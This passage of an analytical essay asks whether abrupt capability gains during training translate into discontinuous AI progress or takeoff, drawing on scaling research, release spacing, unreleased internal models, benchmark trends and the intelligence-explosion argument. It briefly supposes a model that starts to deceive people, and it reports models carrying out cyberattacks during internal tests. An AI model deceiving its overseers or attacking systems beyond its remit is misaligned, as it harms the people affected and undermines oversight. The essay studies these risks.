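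This forecast spans a thousandfold increase in compute, or about five years of growth if compute grows fourfold each year. The median error was 4.3 points across several families of models and three mathematics and general-knowledge tests, compared with 21 points for the standard method.

The best Delphi forecast needed a stronger model that was given the solution and influenced each word of the answer. Simpler hints also require a worked solution. Solutions are easy to get for school mathematics, and a developer could prepare them for some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer with a known weakness, but the requirement is a serious obstacle for abilities that nobody has thought to test or tasks that nobody can yet do. The main comparisons also leave out tests on which every model scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear.

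### Changes after pretraining

Most of this research varies the size of a model or the amount of text it learns from. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favor the approaches that work better. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can change test scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining would miss such a gain.

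It is less clear whether reinforcement learning produces jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained this way as moving from following procedures to planning a strategy. That would be a change in kind, but the description doesn't show how quickly it happens. To measure that, an experiment would have to save a model at short intervals during reinforcement learning, repeat the run with several seeds, and score the results with partial credit.

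Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested the hint method on families of models that had gone through this later training, which is somewhat reassuring. But the models in each family were trained in much the same way and differed mainly in size. It is easier to predict how a larger model in a family will perform than to predict what a new training method will do.

### Are the jumps real, and can people see them coming?

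Some of the jumps are real. Changing the scoring removes the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, and probably many others, but not the threshold in Du and colleagues' exam results or the two clusters in Zhao and colleagues' networks. Still, neither result quite shows an ability appearing suddenly at a fixed size. Exam scores rose gradually past the threshold, and the chance that a network learned long addition increased gradually once it was possible at all.

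Whether a jump is real and whether people can predict it are separate questions. Researchers can now forecast some scores well before models rise above chance, as long as they have the right test, solutions or training examples, and a series of models built in the same way. If they forecast a real jump, developers have time to prepare. Wei and colleagues' definition, under which emergent abilities cannot be predicted from smaller models' scores, is still correct if the forecaster has only those scores. Fine-tuning and hints improve forecasts because they extract more information from the same small models.

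A jump that is an artefact of scoring can still surprise people. Snell and colleagues point out that sometimes the all-or-nothing result is what matters. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program for breaking into a computer either gets in or doesn't. The success rate on a long task can also rise quickly as its steps become more reliable, and the effects will be the same whether or not anyone calls the change emergent. Developers who record only complete successes will see only failures before the rise, but they can estimate when the whole task will start to work if they also measure the separate steps.

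## Does a jump within one training run imply a jump between successive AI systems?

Step 4 of the argument is that a jump during training becomes a jump between successive systems. Critics object most strongly to this step, because training one network is a different process from developing a technology. Developers normally finish training a model before anyone outside the company uses it. People then compare it with the finished models they already know, and few ever see it partway through training, before it gained a particular skill.

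### Steep learning without a jump

In 2018, Christiano and Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, wrote about takeoff speed. Yudkowsky responded to Grace on Twitter and quoted Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares had found that people who used the word "discontinuity" to describe his position had usually misunderstood it.

Soares mainly argued that some new AI designs will improve very steeply when they first start to work, as Google's search engine did when it went from not working to working a little. He expected different groups to build AI in different ways, with each system following its own curve of improvement as its makers build it and it learns. He thought a new system might sometimes overtake all human knowledge within an afternoon.

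His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for several board games. Nobody claims that its learning curve had massive discontinuities, but it was more than a slightly better-trained copy of the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind had substantially redesigned the program, and the new version learned much faster.

A steep learning curve can produce a jump between systems without any abrupt transition in training. Suppose the best existing system scores 100 on some test, and such systems have been gaining 10 points a year. A new design starts at zero and improves in a straight line, gaining 50 points a day. After ten days it scores 500, which is 400 points above the previous best, or 40 years of progress at the old rate.

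Soares expected AI systems that rewrite themselves to improve in leaps. But he thought the central disagreement was whether early AGI would improve mainly because existing systems moved up their curves or because new systems arrived on steeper ones. Grokking doesn't help settle that, because the network's design stays fixed throughout.

AlphaZero is also weak evidence for Soares's view. AI Impacts had not investigated whether it was a discontinuity, and asked whether anyone had previously put much effort into making one system play many games. If few people had tried, a large gain would be less surprising. The group also thought that one discontinuity among many areas of AI progress would do little to raise the chance of another.

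Grace replied on Facebook that by "discontinuity" she usually meant one system doing much better than a previous one. She didn't see why a jump in training would matter unless it made the new system discontinuously better than its predecessor, and in that case she thought it made more sense to talk about the difference between the systems.

### Two models that learn the same skill

Suppose a developer trains models A and B for 100 days each. Both acquire a skill over two days, A at day 40 and B at day 20. The finished models score 95% and 96%, so customers notice almost no difference. If the developer instead stopped A on day 39 and B on day 23, only B would have the skill.

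| Model | Skill appears | Training ends | Score at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full run | days 40–42 | day 100 | 95% |
| B, full run | days 20–22 | day 100 | 96% |
| A, stopped early | not yet | day 39 | 3% |
| B, stopped early | days 20–22 | day 23 | 95% |

Both networks learn exactly as before, but customers now see a jump of 92 percentage points. The size of the jump also depends on how abruptly A learned. If A had improved at a steady rate from day 0 to day 42, it would have scored about 88% on day 39, and customers would have seen a rise of only about seven points.

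Developers don't choose stopping points to suit an example, so a finished model may rarely have only part of a skill. Suppose each new model uses a fixed multiple of the last one's compute, and all the models follow the same curve of skill against compute. The table gives the chance that no finished model falls within the rise, both for a rise that takes a 5% increase in total compute, like model A's between days 40 and 42, and for one that takes a fourfold increase.

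| Compute relative to the last model | Skill rises over 5% more compute | Skill rises over 4 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 90% | 0% |
| 3 times | 96% | 0% |
| 5 times | 97% | 14% |
| 100 times | 99% | 70% |

So abrupt learning can make a skill much more likely to go from absent to present between two releases. The calculation is too simple for real models, which differ in design and training data. Luck matters too, since Pythia models of the same size learned to copy numbers at very different times. But luck would be more likely to change which model first has the skill than to produce a model that has only partly learned it.

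Smaller steps between models do little to make a single abrupt skill appear more gradually, but they limit how many other skills appear in the same model. Suppose 1,000 skills appear at evenly spaced points on a logarithmic scale as compute grows a hundredfold. A developer who makes that increase in one step gains all 1,000 at once, while one who increases compute by a factor of 1.6 each time gains about 100 per model. Li and colleagues found that a model groks different groups of training data at different times, which is consistent with this because a run will then end after some transitions and before others.

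A jump during training becomes a jump in the general capability of released systems only if the transition falls between two successive models. The newer model must also have far more compute than the older one, or an equivalent improvement in method, with few other models in between. The skill gained in the transition must matter for much of what the model does. But if the lack of a single skill, such as planning, limited everything else, even a small increase in compute could be enough.

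AI developers could also avoid stopping just before a valuable transition, but only if they could forecast the skill it would bring. AI Impacts gives the example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so they would reach it early, and buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Bullet speed might then jump without any large jump in value for money.

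### How far apart are successive models?

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that each whole-numbered version of OpenAI's GPT usually used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 was an exception, and probably used less than GPT-4.5. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year.

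Compute became a poorer guide to the size of the step between successive AI systems because developers found a better way to use it. Before about September 2024, most models received about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in the training that followed. New methods for training "reasoning models" then made the later stage much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimated that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

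A new method can therefore have the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, even if the next model uses less compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this later training was growing tenfold every four months, a pace it thought developers could not sustain for much more than a year. If a skill appeared abruptly at this stage, the steps between models could be large enough to hide the transition, even if total training compute hardly changed.

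Estimates for Anthropic's models also suggest small steps in total compute. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10²⁵ and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, which would make the last step a little over fourfold. These figures are very uncertain. The plausible range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and Epoch inferred the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its test scores.

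Hundredfold increases are also becoming harder to pay for. An analyst interviewed for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which the analyst considered unrealistic. One every three years might be feasible if capacity grew fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years, and a company would normally release several models in that time.

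How large a step looks also depends on which models people compare. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both improved dramatically on their predecessors when it compared only major versions. But OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.5 before GPT-5, so anyone who followed the smaller releases saw the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in stages.

Competitors' models fill some of the remaining gaps between one company's releases. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading US developers usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Even if one company's new model were far more capable than its last, customers might already have used a competitor's model with capabilities between the two.

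### Models that outsiders don't see

Companies often use a model internally before they release it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal testing and revision. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as spending months inside their companies.

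Some models may never be released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest announced model. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it.

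The gap between Model 2 and Mythos 5 depends on the test. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on an index of overall capability, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. So a newer model can be worse than an older one at a particular kind of work, and outsiders who saw only the released models would have missed that scores recovered with Model 2.

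Unreleased models make progress look more sudden to the public than it is. If Anthropic's next release were well ahead of Mythos 5, the public would see one large step where the company's staff had seen at least two smaller ones. The staff would have had more warning than regulators and rival companies, which matters if the staff are the ones who need to adapt the safety measures.

Outside researchers can't easily check how many steps there were. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, the evaluation group METR used internal information from Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the group had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear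 unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that OpenAI also had unreleased models, and that employees of both companies were worried about them.

These models can affect the world before their release. SiliconANGLE reports that three of Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and that one of them was unreleased at the time. A sudden gain in hacking ability could therefore do damage during testing, before customers could compare the new model with an old one. Grace's definition covers this case only if the comparison includes unreleased systems.

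Having the intermediate models doesn't rule out surprises either. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its safety case that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale." The company also described a larger jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than from Mythos 5 to Model 2. Without detailed training curves, outsiders can't tell whether an abrupt transition contributed to the larger jump or whether it came from more compute and better methods.

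### Three kinds of discontinuity

In *takes on takeoff*, Leo Gao sorts the possible sources of a discontinuity into three scenarios. Small-network experiments are much more relevant to some than to others.

One is a breakthrough, in which a group discovers a technique that nobody had thought of or gotten to work. Gao was very uncertain how likely this is. It depends on how efficiently researchers find and exploit good ideas, and on whether a new technique works very well immediately or takes time to catch up with the best existing systems. Soares's rebuilt AlphaZero falls in this category.

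Experiments on grokking are almost irrelevant to breakthroughs. The nearest small-scale evidence comes from Olsson and colleagues, who let a single attention head blend neighbouring tokens. This small design change gave one-layer models an ability they had lacked, but the researchers already knew which mechanism was missing, and larger models already had it.

In another scenario, a different kind of thinking starts to work once models are large enough. It might come from an old idea that needed more compute, in which case many groups would probably discover it around the same time. It might also emerge in the network without any change in technique, which Gao describes as a kind of grokking at scale. For example, a model above a certain size might start searching internally for ways to achieve its own goals, and then behave quite differently in new situations.

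Small networks are most informative about this second scenario. Nanda's network went from memorising sums to calculating them by rotation, so training can replace one mechanism with another that generalises far better. Zhao and colleagues found that no one-layer network could add the longest numbers, while some three-layer networks could, so a mechanism can also require a minimum size. But these were tiny networks learning narrow tasks. The results give no reason to think that a broadly useful mechanism will first appear in models slightly larger than today's largest, rather than having already appeared in much smaller ones.

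In Gao's remaining scenario, more of the same thinking crosses a threshold, and the model's behaviour changes a lot although its internal structure changes little. For instance, its concepts might drift gradually away from people's until it suddenly starts to deceive them. Gao is somewhat more hopeful about safety here, because some properties of the model might stay the same across the threshold.

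The percolation experiment by Lubana and colleagues is a small example because a model that gathers more facts of the same kind can begin to link them. Another example is a long task whose steps all become slightly more reliable. Neither depends on an abrupt transition during training, so someone could dismiss grokking and still expect this kind of discontinuity.

### Category error or missing premises?

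A category error treats one kind of thing as if it were another, as in asking how much Tuesday weighs. No evidence could make that question sensible. An argument with missing premises also fails as it stands, but it would work if those premises were true.

One objection is that the argument makes a category error. A training curve follows one network through an automatic procedure, while a record of AI progress compares systems that different people designed, funded and released. A child may learn to ride a bicycle in one afternoon, but that is no reason to expect the share of adults who can ride to jump from one generation to the next, however many children learn that quickly.

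A stronger version of this objection builds on Grace's reply. Once researchers have tested two finished systems, the results show whether there was a jump between them, and the training curves add nothing to that comparison. If the newer system is only slightly better, there was no jump, however suddenly it improved during training. The objection applies well to Steinhardt's timeline, which puts grokking beside turning points in the history of AI.

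The case for saying that the inference is missing premises is that a released model is the end of a training curve, so progress within a training run is causally connected to progress between systems. In the example of models A and B, changing the stopping points was enough to turn a jump within a run into a jump between systems. Grace allows for this by considering what follows if a jump in training makes a new system much better than the last.

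Training curves can also help a forecaster who doesn't yet have both systems to compare. In the calculation with fivefold steps, the chance that customers never see a half-working version is 14% for the gradual skill and 97% for the abrupt one. And if a system kept learning while people used it, the public would see part of its training curve. Soares's imagined system, which overtakes human knowledge in an afternoon, comes close to this.

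The argument is therefore better described as missing premises, but it depends mostly on those premises. They concern how much developers change between models, how many models come in between, and how widely a skill matters, and small networks provide little evidence about any of these. The conditions are easy to meet for a narrow skill, but recent releases mostly don't meet them for general capability, because developers usually increase compute by much less than a hundredfold at each step and rivals are close behind.

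Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about the gradualist side. He found it hard to tell which of Grace's arguments used average rates of technological progress to infer something about how AI develops, and which grouped AI with other technologies and demanded strong proof that it was different. A low historical rate of discontinuities is evidence about AI only if AI develops in a sufficiently similar way to other technologies.

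A developer could test step 4 directly with saved copies of two successive models. It would identify the skills that only the newer model has, check whether they appeared abruptly during that model's training, and then train the older model for longer. If the same skills soon appeared, much of the difference between the two releases would have come from when the older model's training stopped.

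## Has measured AI progress been smooth or jumpy?

If jumps during training regularly caused jumps between successive systems, the record of AI progress should contain some large ones. Progress has been fast and has sped up since 2024, but on broad measures of capability, no leading model since GPT-4 appears to have jumped ahead by as much as a year of progress.

### Ten jumps in older technologies

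AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) searched the history of technology for a baseline to compare AI with. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to a hundred years or more. Many of these jumps came from sparse or noisy data. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that clearly broke with an established trend.

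| Event | Date | Measure | Years skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
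| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold on a second measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the Atlantic flight as an example. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't go far. Planes then improved for years without affecting the Atlantic speed record. When one could cross without stopping, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Someone who had followed both the speed and the range of planes could have predicted this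 jump.

Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those 15, at least one coincided with a jump. Jumps were most common in product features that were not the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was enormous, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years.

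About a third of the trends had a clear jump worth over a century of progress. That is a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumps. In any given year, the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend, so forecasters can't ignore them. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no jump worth even ten years of progress, though Grace notes that two trends are not many.

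### Two scales for AI

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-term progress, because weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining dozens of benchmarks of varying difficulty. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out for mathematics questions, a model's chance of answering correctly is

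1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty has a 27% chance, a model level with it 50%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

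METR's time horizon measures AI against the time people need for a task. The group pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it is not how long the model can work alone. It also doesn't apply to every kind of work, because the tasks used to measure it are self-contained and a computer can check the results.

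Individual measurements are imprecise. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### Faster growth since 2024

A discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense is a jump in a trend's level, not a change in its slope. If an index has been rising by 8 points a year and growth speeds up to 15 points a year, the next day's model is barely ahead of the old trend, but after a year the best model is 7 points ahead. If instead one model adds 8 points at once and growth then returns to its old pace, that model is a year ahead of the old trend, and later models keep the same lead.

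Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024. It also found that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. A 40% acceleration would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

The change looks larger with METR's newer tasks. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, so the doubling time fell from nearly eight months to under four. But some of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimates for the same models changed, falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5.

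In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight shapes of curve by fitting each to older results and checking how well it predicted newer ones. On three measures (its main index, the time horizon and an index of mathematics), a pair of straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for a distinct jump is not strong. On a fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a single straight line fitted best.

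Epoch AI's published scores give a rough size for the jump. The largest increase in the record between GPT-4 and the end of 2025 came from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It scored 142.3 in December 2024, up from a record of 136.4 three months earlier. The record had been rising by about 7 points a year since GPT-4, so o1 delivered about ten months of progress in three and put the record about seven months ahead of its earlier trend.

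### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is the best recent candidate for a jump. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch's index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company's best earlier models had followed a nearly straight line on this index, and Mythos Preview scored above that line.

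To measure the bend, Anthropic fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which of three models marked the break. The highest figure comes from putting the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and implies about 8.6 months of progress in two months. But the scores read off the chart rose by roughly eight points, which is only about six months of progress at the earlier pace of nearly 16 points a year.

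AI Impacts' formula subtracts the two months that actually passed. That reduces the six and 8.6 months of progress to four and 6.6, so Mythos Preview jumped ahead by about four to seven months. AI Impacts' threshold for even a moderate discontinuity is ten years, about 18 to 30 times as much.

A jump could be much larger than any measured so far and still fall well short of ten years of progress. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index in November 2025, and GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scored 119. If one developer had gone from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro overnight, the jump would have covered less than four years of progress. The absence of a ten-year jump is therefore weak reassurance, and it is more informative that the measured jumps are all under a year.

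Even the smaller jump may have occurred at Anthropic rather than across AI as a whole. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch's scale. That is on trend, since growth of about 16 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 would have brought the best model to about 160 by April. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only 150 in the same month as Gemini 3 Pro, so Anthropic had some catching up to do. However, a commenter pointed out that the outside estimates were Anthropic's own scores converted to Epoch's scale, so they help compare the model with others but are not an independent test of it.

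METR's time horizon can't show whether Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the result is best treated as "at least 16 hours". Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and at tenfold growth a year, a model two months later should reach nearly 18. An on-trend model and one far ahead of the trend would therefore both have exceeded 16 hours. Todd estimated from Anthropic's index that the true figure might be around 40 hours, longer than any task in the set.

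The clearest lead over the trend was in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known software weakness. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

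Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses in the first place. After 21 large organisations or others gained access to the model, the number of serious weaknesses those organisations reported rose, reaching 262% above the 2025 level in May. But spending on the search for weaknesses had also risen sharply. In curl, heavily checked software that earlier AI tools had examined, the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

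A lead of seven months is far below AI Impacts' threshold, but it can still change what defenders have to do. Earlier models could rarely exploit a weakness to run arbitrary code on the target computer, while Mythos Preview often could. Epoch AI concluded that making such abilities widely available would probably force people to fix weaknesses much faster.

### Readings from late 2026

Later models help to show whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or part of a steeper trend. Anthropic announced the first of them, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days later. It was back on the company's earlier trend line, which suggests the jump was a one-off. But Opus 4.7 was probably a smaller model, so it isn't a fair test of the best Anthropic could do.

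METR's November 2026 assessment covers a longer period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A single jump probably can't account for this. If growth had continued at its old pace for a year, apart from one jump that skipped four to seven months, the average rate for the year would have been about 1.3 to 1.6 times the old one. The estimate is 1.9, so other models in that year probably beat the old trend too, although the lower end of the interval, 1.5, is compatible with a single jump.

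The figure also depends heavily on method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration would come from faulty measurement of the older models.

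Overall, the late-2026 evidence favours a faster rate of progress over a sudden jump in capability. METR thinks most of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with the research, which would be a different cause from abrupt learning inside a network.

### Does capability have a natural scale?

Critics object that none of these graphs has a meaningful vertical axis. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. In Epoch's index, the distance between scores of 27% and 88% counts as three units because researchers chose the logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves might fit the data about as well and space the models differently.

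The choice of scale can greatly change how large a jump in time horizon appears. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve. If capability is proportional to hours, the step between these two models was larger than all previous progress in AI. If each doubling counts as the same amount of progress, the step was about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 14 from one second to five hours. The assumed trend matters in a similar way for the *Great Eastern*, a ship whose size was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

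The two AI scales may also share a distortion. Many tests introduced from 2024 onwards involve mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which suit reasoning models. If these tests separate models more sharply than older tests did, combining the two sets could make steady progress look like acceleration. METR's scale combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and a small gain in reliability raises success more on the longer ones, as in the example of tasks that need 50 skills. The agreement between the two scales about 2024 is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

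A METR author accepts that individual time-horizon measurements are imprecise but defends the long-run trend because it covers a wide range of horizons. The slope hardly changes whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. This addresses worries about noise well, but it doesn't show that doublings are the right unit for measuring progress.

A better reply is to use measurements that depend only on the order of the models, such as the time rivals take to catch up. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis doesn't change these measurements. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 in less than four months. Catch-up time is an imperfect substitute for years skipped, because one company's breakthrough may help or spur its rivals to move faster.

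Revenue is another measure with a natural unit. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Growth also accelerated here without an obvious break, though part of the acceleration came from Anthropic, the faster-growing company, becoming a larger share of the total.

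Very large jumps also remain large when progress is measured on a different scale. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Even counted in doublings, which makes the jump look as small as it reasonably can, that was over 5,000 years of progress at the old rate. The objection about scales is therefore a serious problem for a claim that progress is 1.4 or 1.9 times as fast as before, but a much smaller one for the claim that AI has not yet had a jump that large.

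### Training transitions in the record

Every large language model in this record presumably went through many abrupt transitions during training, and the finished models' scores reflect the combined effect of those transitions. If the transitions usually produced jumps in general capability between systems, some new models should have been years ahead of the trend. None was, which is evidence that steps 3 and 4 of the argument don't describe AI so far.

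The absence of very large jumps so far is limited evidence about the next model. On Epoch's index, a new model set the record only about twelve times between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. If each new record had an independent 22% chance of being a very large jump, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in twelve. An average over many benchmarks can also hide a jump in a single skill.

We also can't tell from the scores what caused any one jump. Todd thought the most likely explanations for Mythos Preview's jump were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify, but kept the details secret.

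Epoch AI found that an early saved copy of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, while the April version was much stronger. This difference fits an abrupt transition late in training, but it also fits steady improvement between the two copies.

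## Could feedback turn a small jump in capability into a discontinuous takeoff?

AI progress has sped up without a large jump, and METR attributes most of the recent speed-up to AI's help with research. That help creates a feedback loop in which a better system helps researchers build its successor sooner, and the successor helps more. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion", and later writers call the process recursive self-improvement. Feedback might turn even a small jump into a large one, so it is the main argument for step 5, that a jump between systems becomes a jump in AI's effects on the world.

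### A chain reaction in Chicago

Yudkowsky compared this loop to a nuclear reactor in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). In 1942 physicists in Chicago built a pile from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, the team pulled out the last control rod in stages. After each of the earlier pulls, the radiation rose and then levelled off. After the final pull of twelve inches, k was 1.0006, and the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes.

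Now suppose that each improvement to AI leads to k further improvements, each of those leads to k more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total from one improvement is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Raising k by 0.09 multiplies the total by ten if k starts at 0.9, but adds only 11% if k starts at 0.1. A small jump in AI's research ability could therefore matter far more near the threshold than well below it.

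When k is above 1, growth sustains itself, though it may start slowly. At k = 1.05, a doubling takes about 14 cycles. The table shows the running total of improvements, including the one that started the chain.

| Cycles | k = 0.95 | k = 1 | k = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| 50 | 18 | 50 | 209 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 2,610 |

Raising k from 0.95 to 1.05 completely changes the eventual outcome, but after ten cycles it means only 13 improvements instead of 8. An observer would have trouble telling whether k was above or below the threshold.

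Growth feels more sudden when cycles are shorter. At k = 1.05, a doubling takes three and a half years if a cycle takes three months, and two weeks if a cycle takes a day. The Chicago pile grew quickly because its cycles were short. At a k of 1.0006, it needed about 1,155 cycles to double, and it doubled in about two minutes, so each cycle must have lasted about a tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky argued that someone who assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56 could have caused a disaster. But Fermi did foresee the change, and even predicted where the pen recording the radiation would stop at the earlier settings. A commenter on the essay objected that Yudkowsky had no comparable model of AI. Yudkowsky had conceded that the analogy was inexact, since programmers can't apply the same improvement to the same code over and over.

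The argument doesn't rely on abrupt learning, because AI's research ability could improve smoothly and still raise k above 1. The essay uses the word "grokking", but in its everyday sense of understanding something deeply. An abrupt transition in training would matter only if it raised k, and it would produce a discontinuity only if k rose well above 1 or the cycles were very short.

### An engine with one part missing

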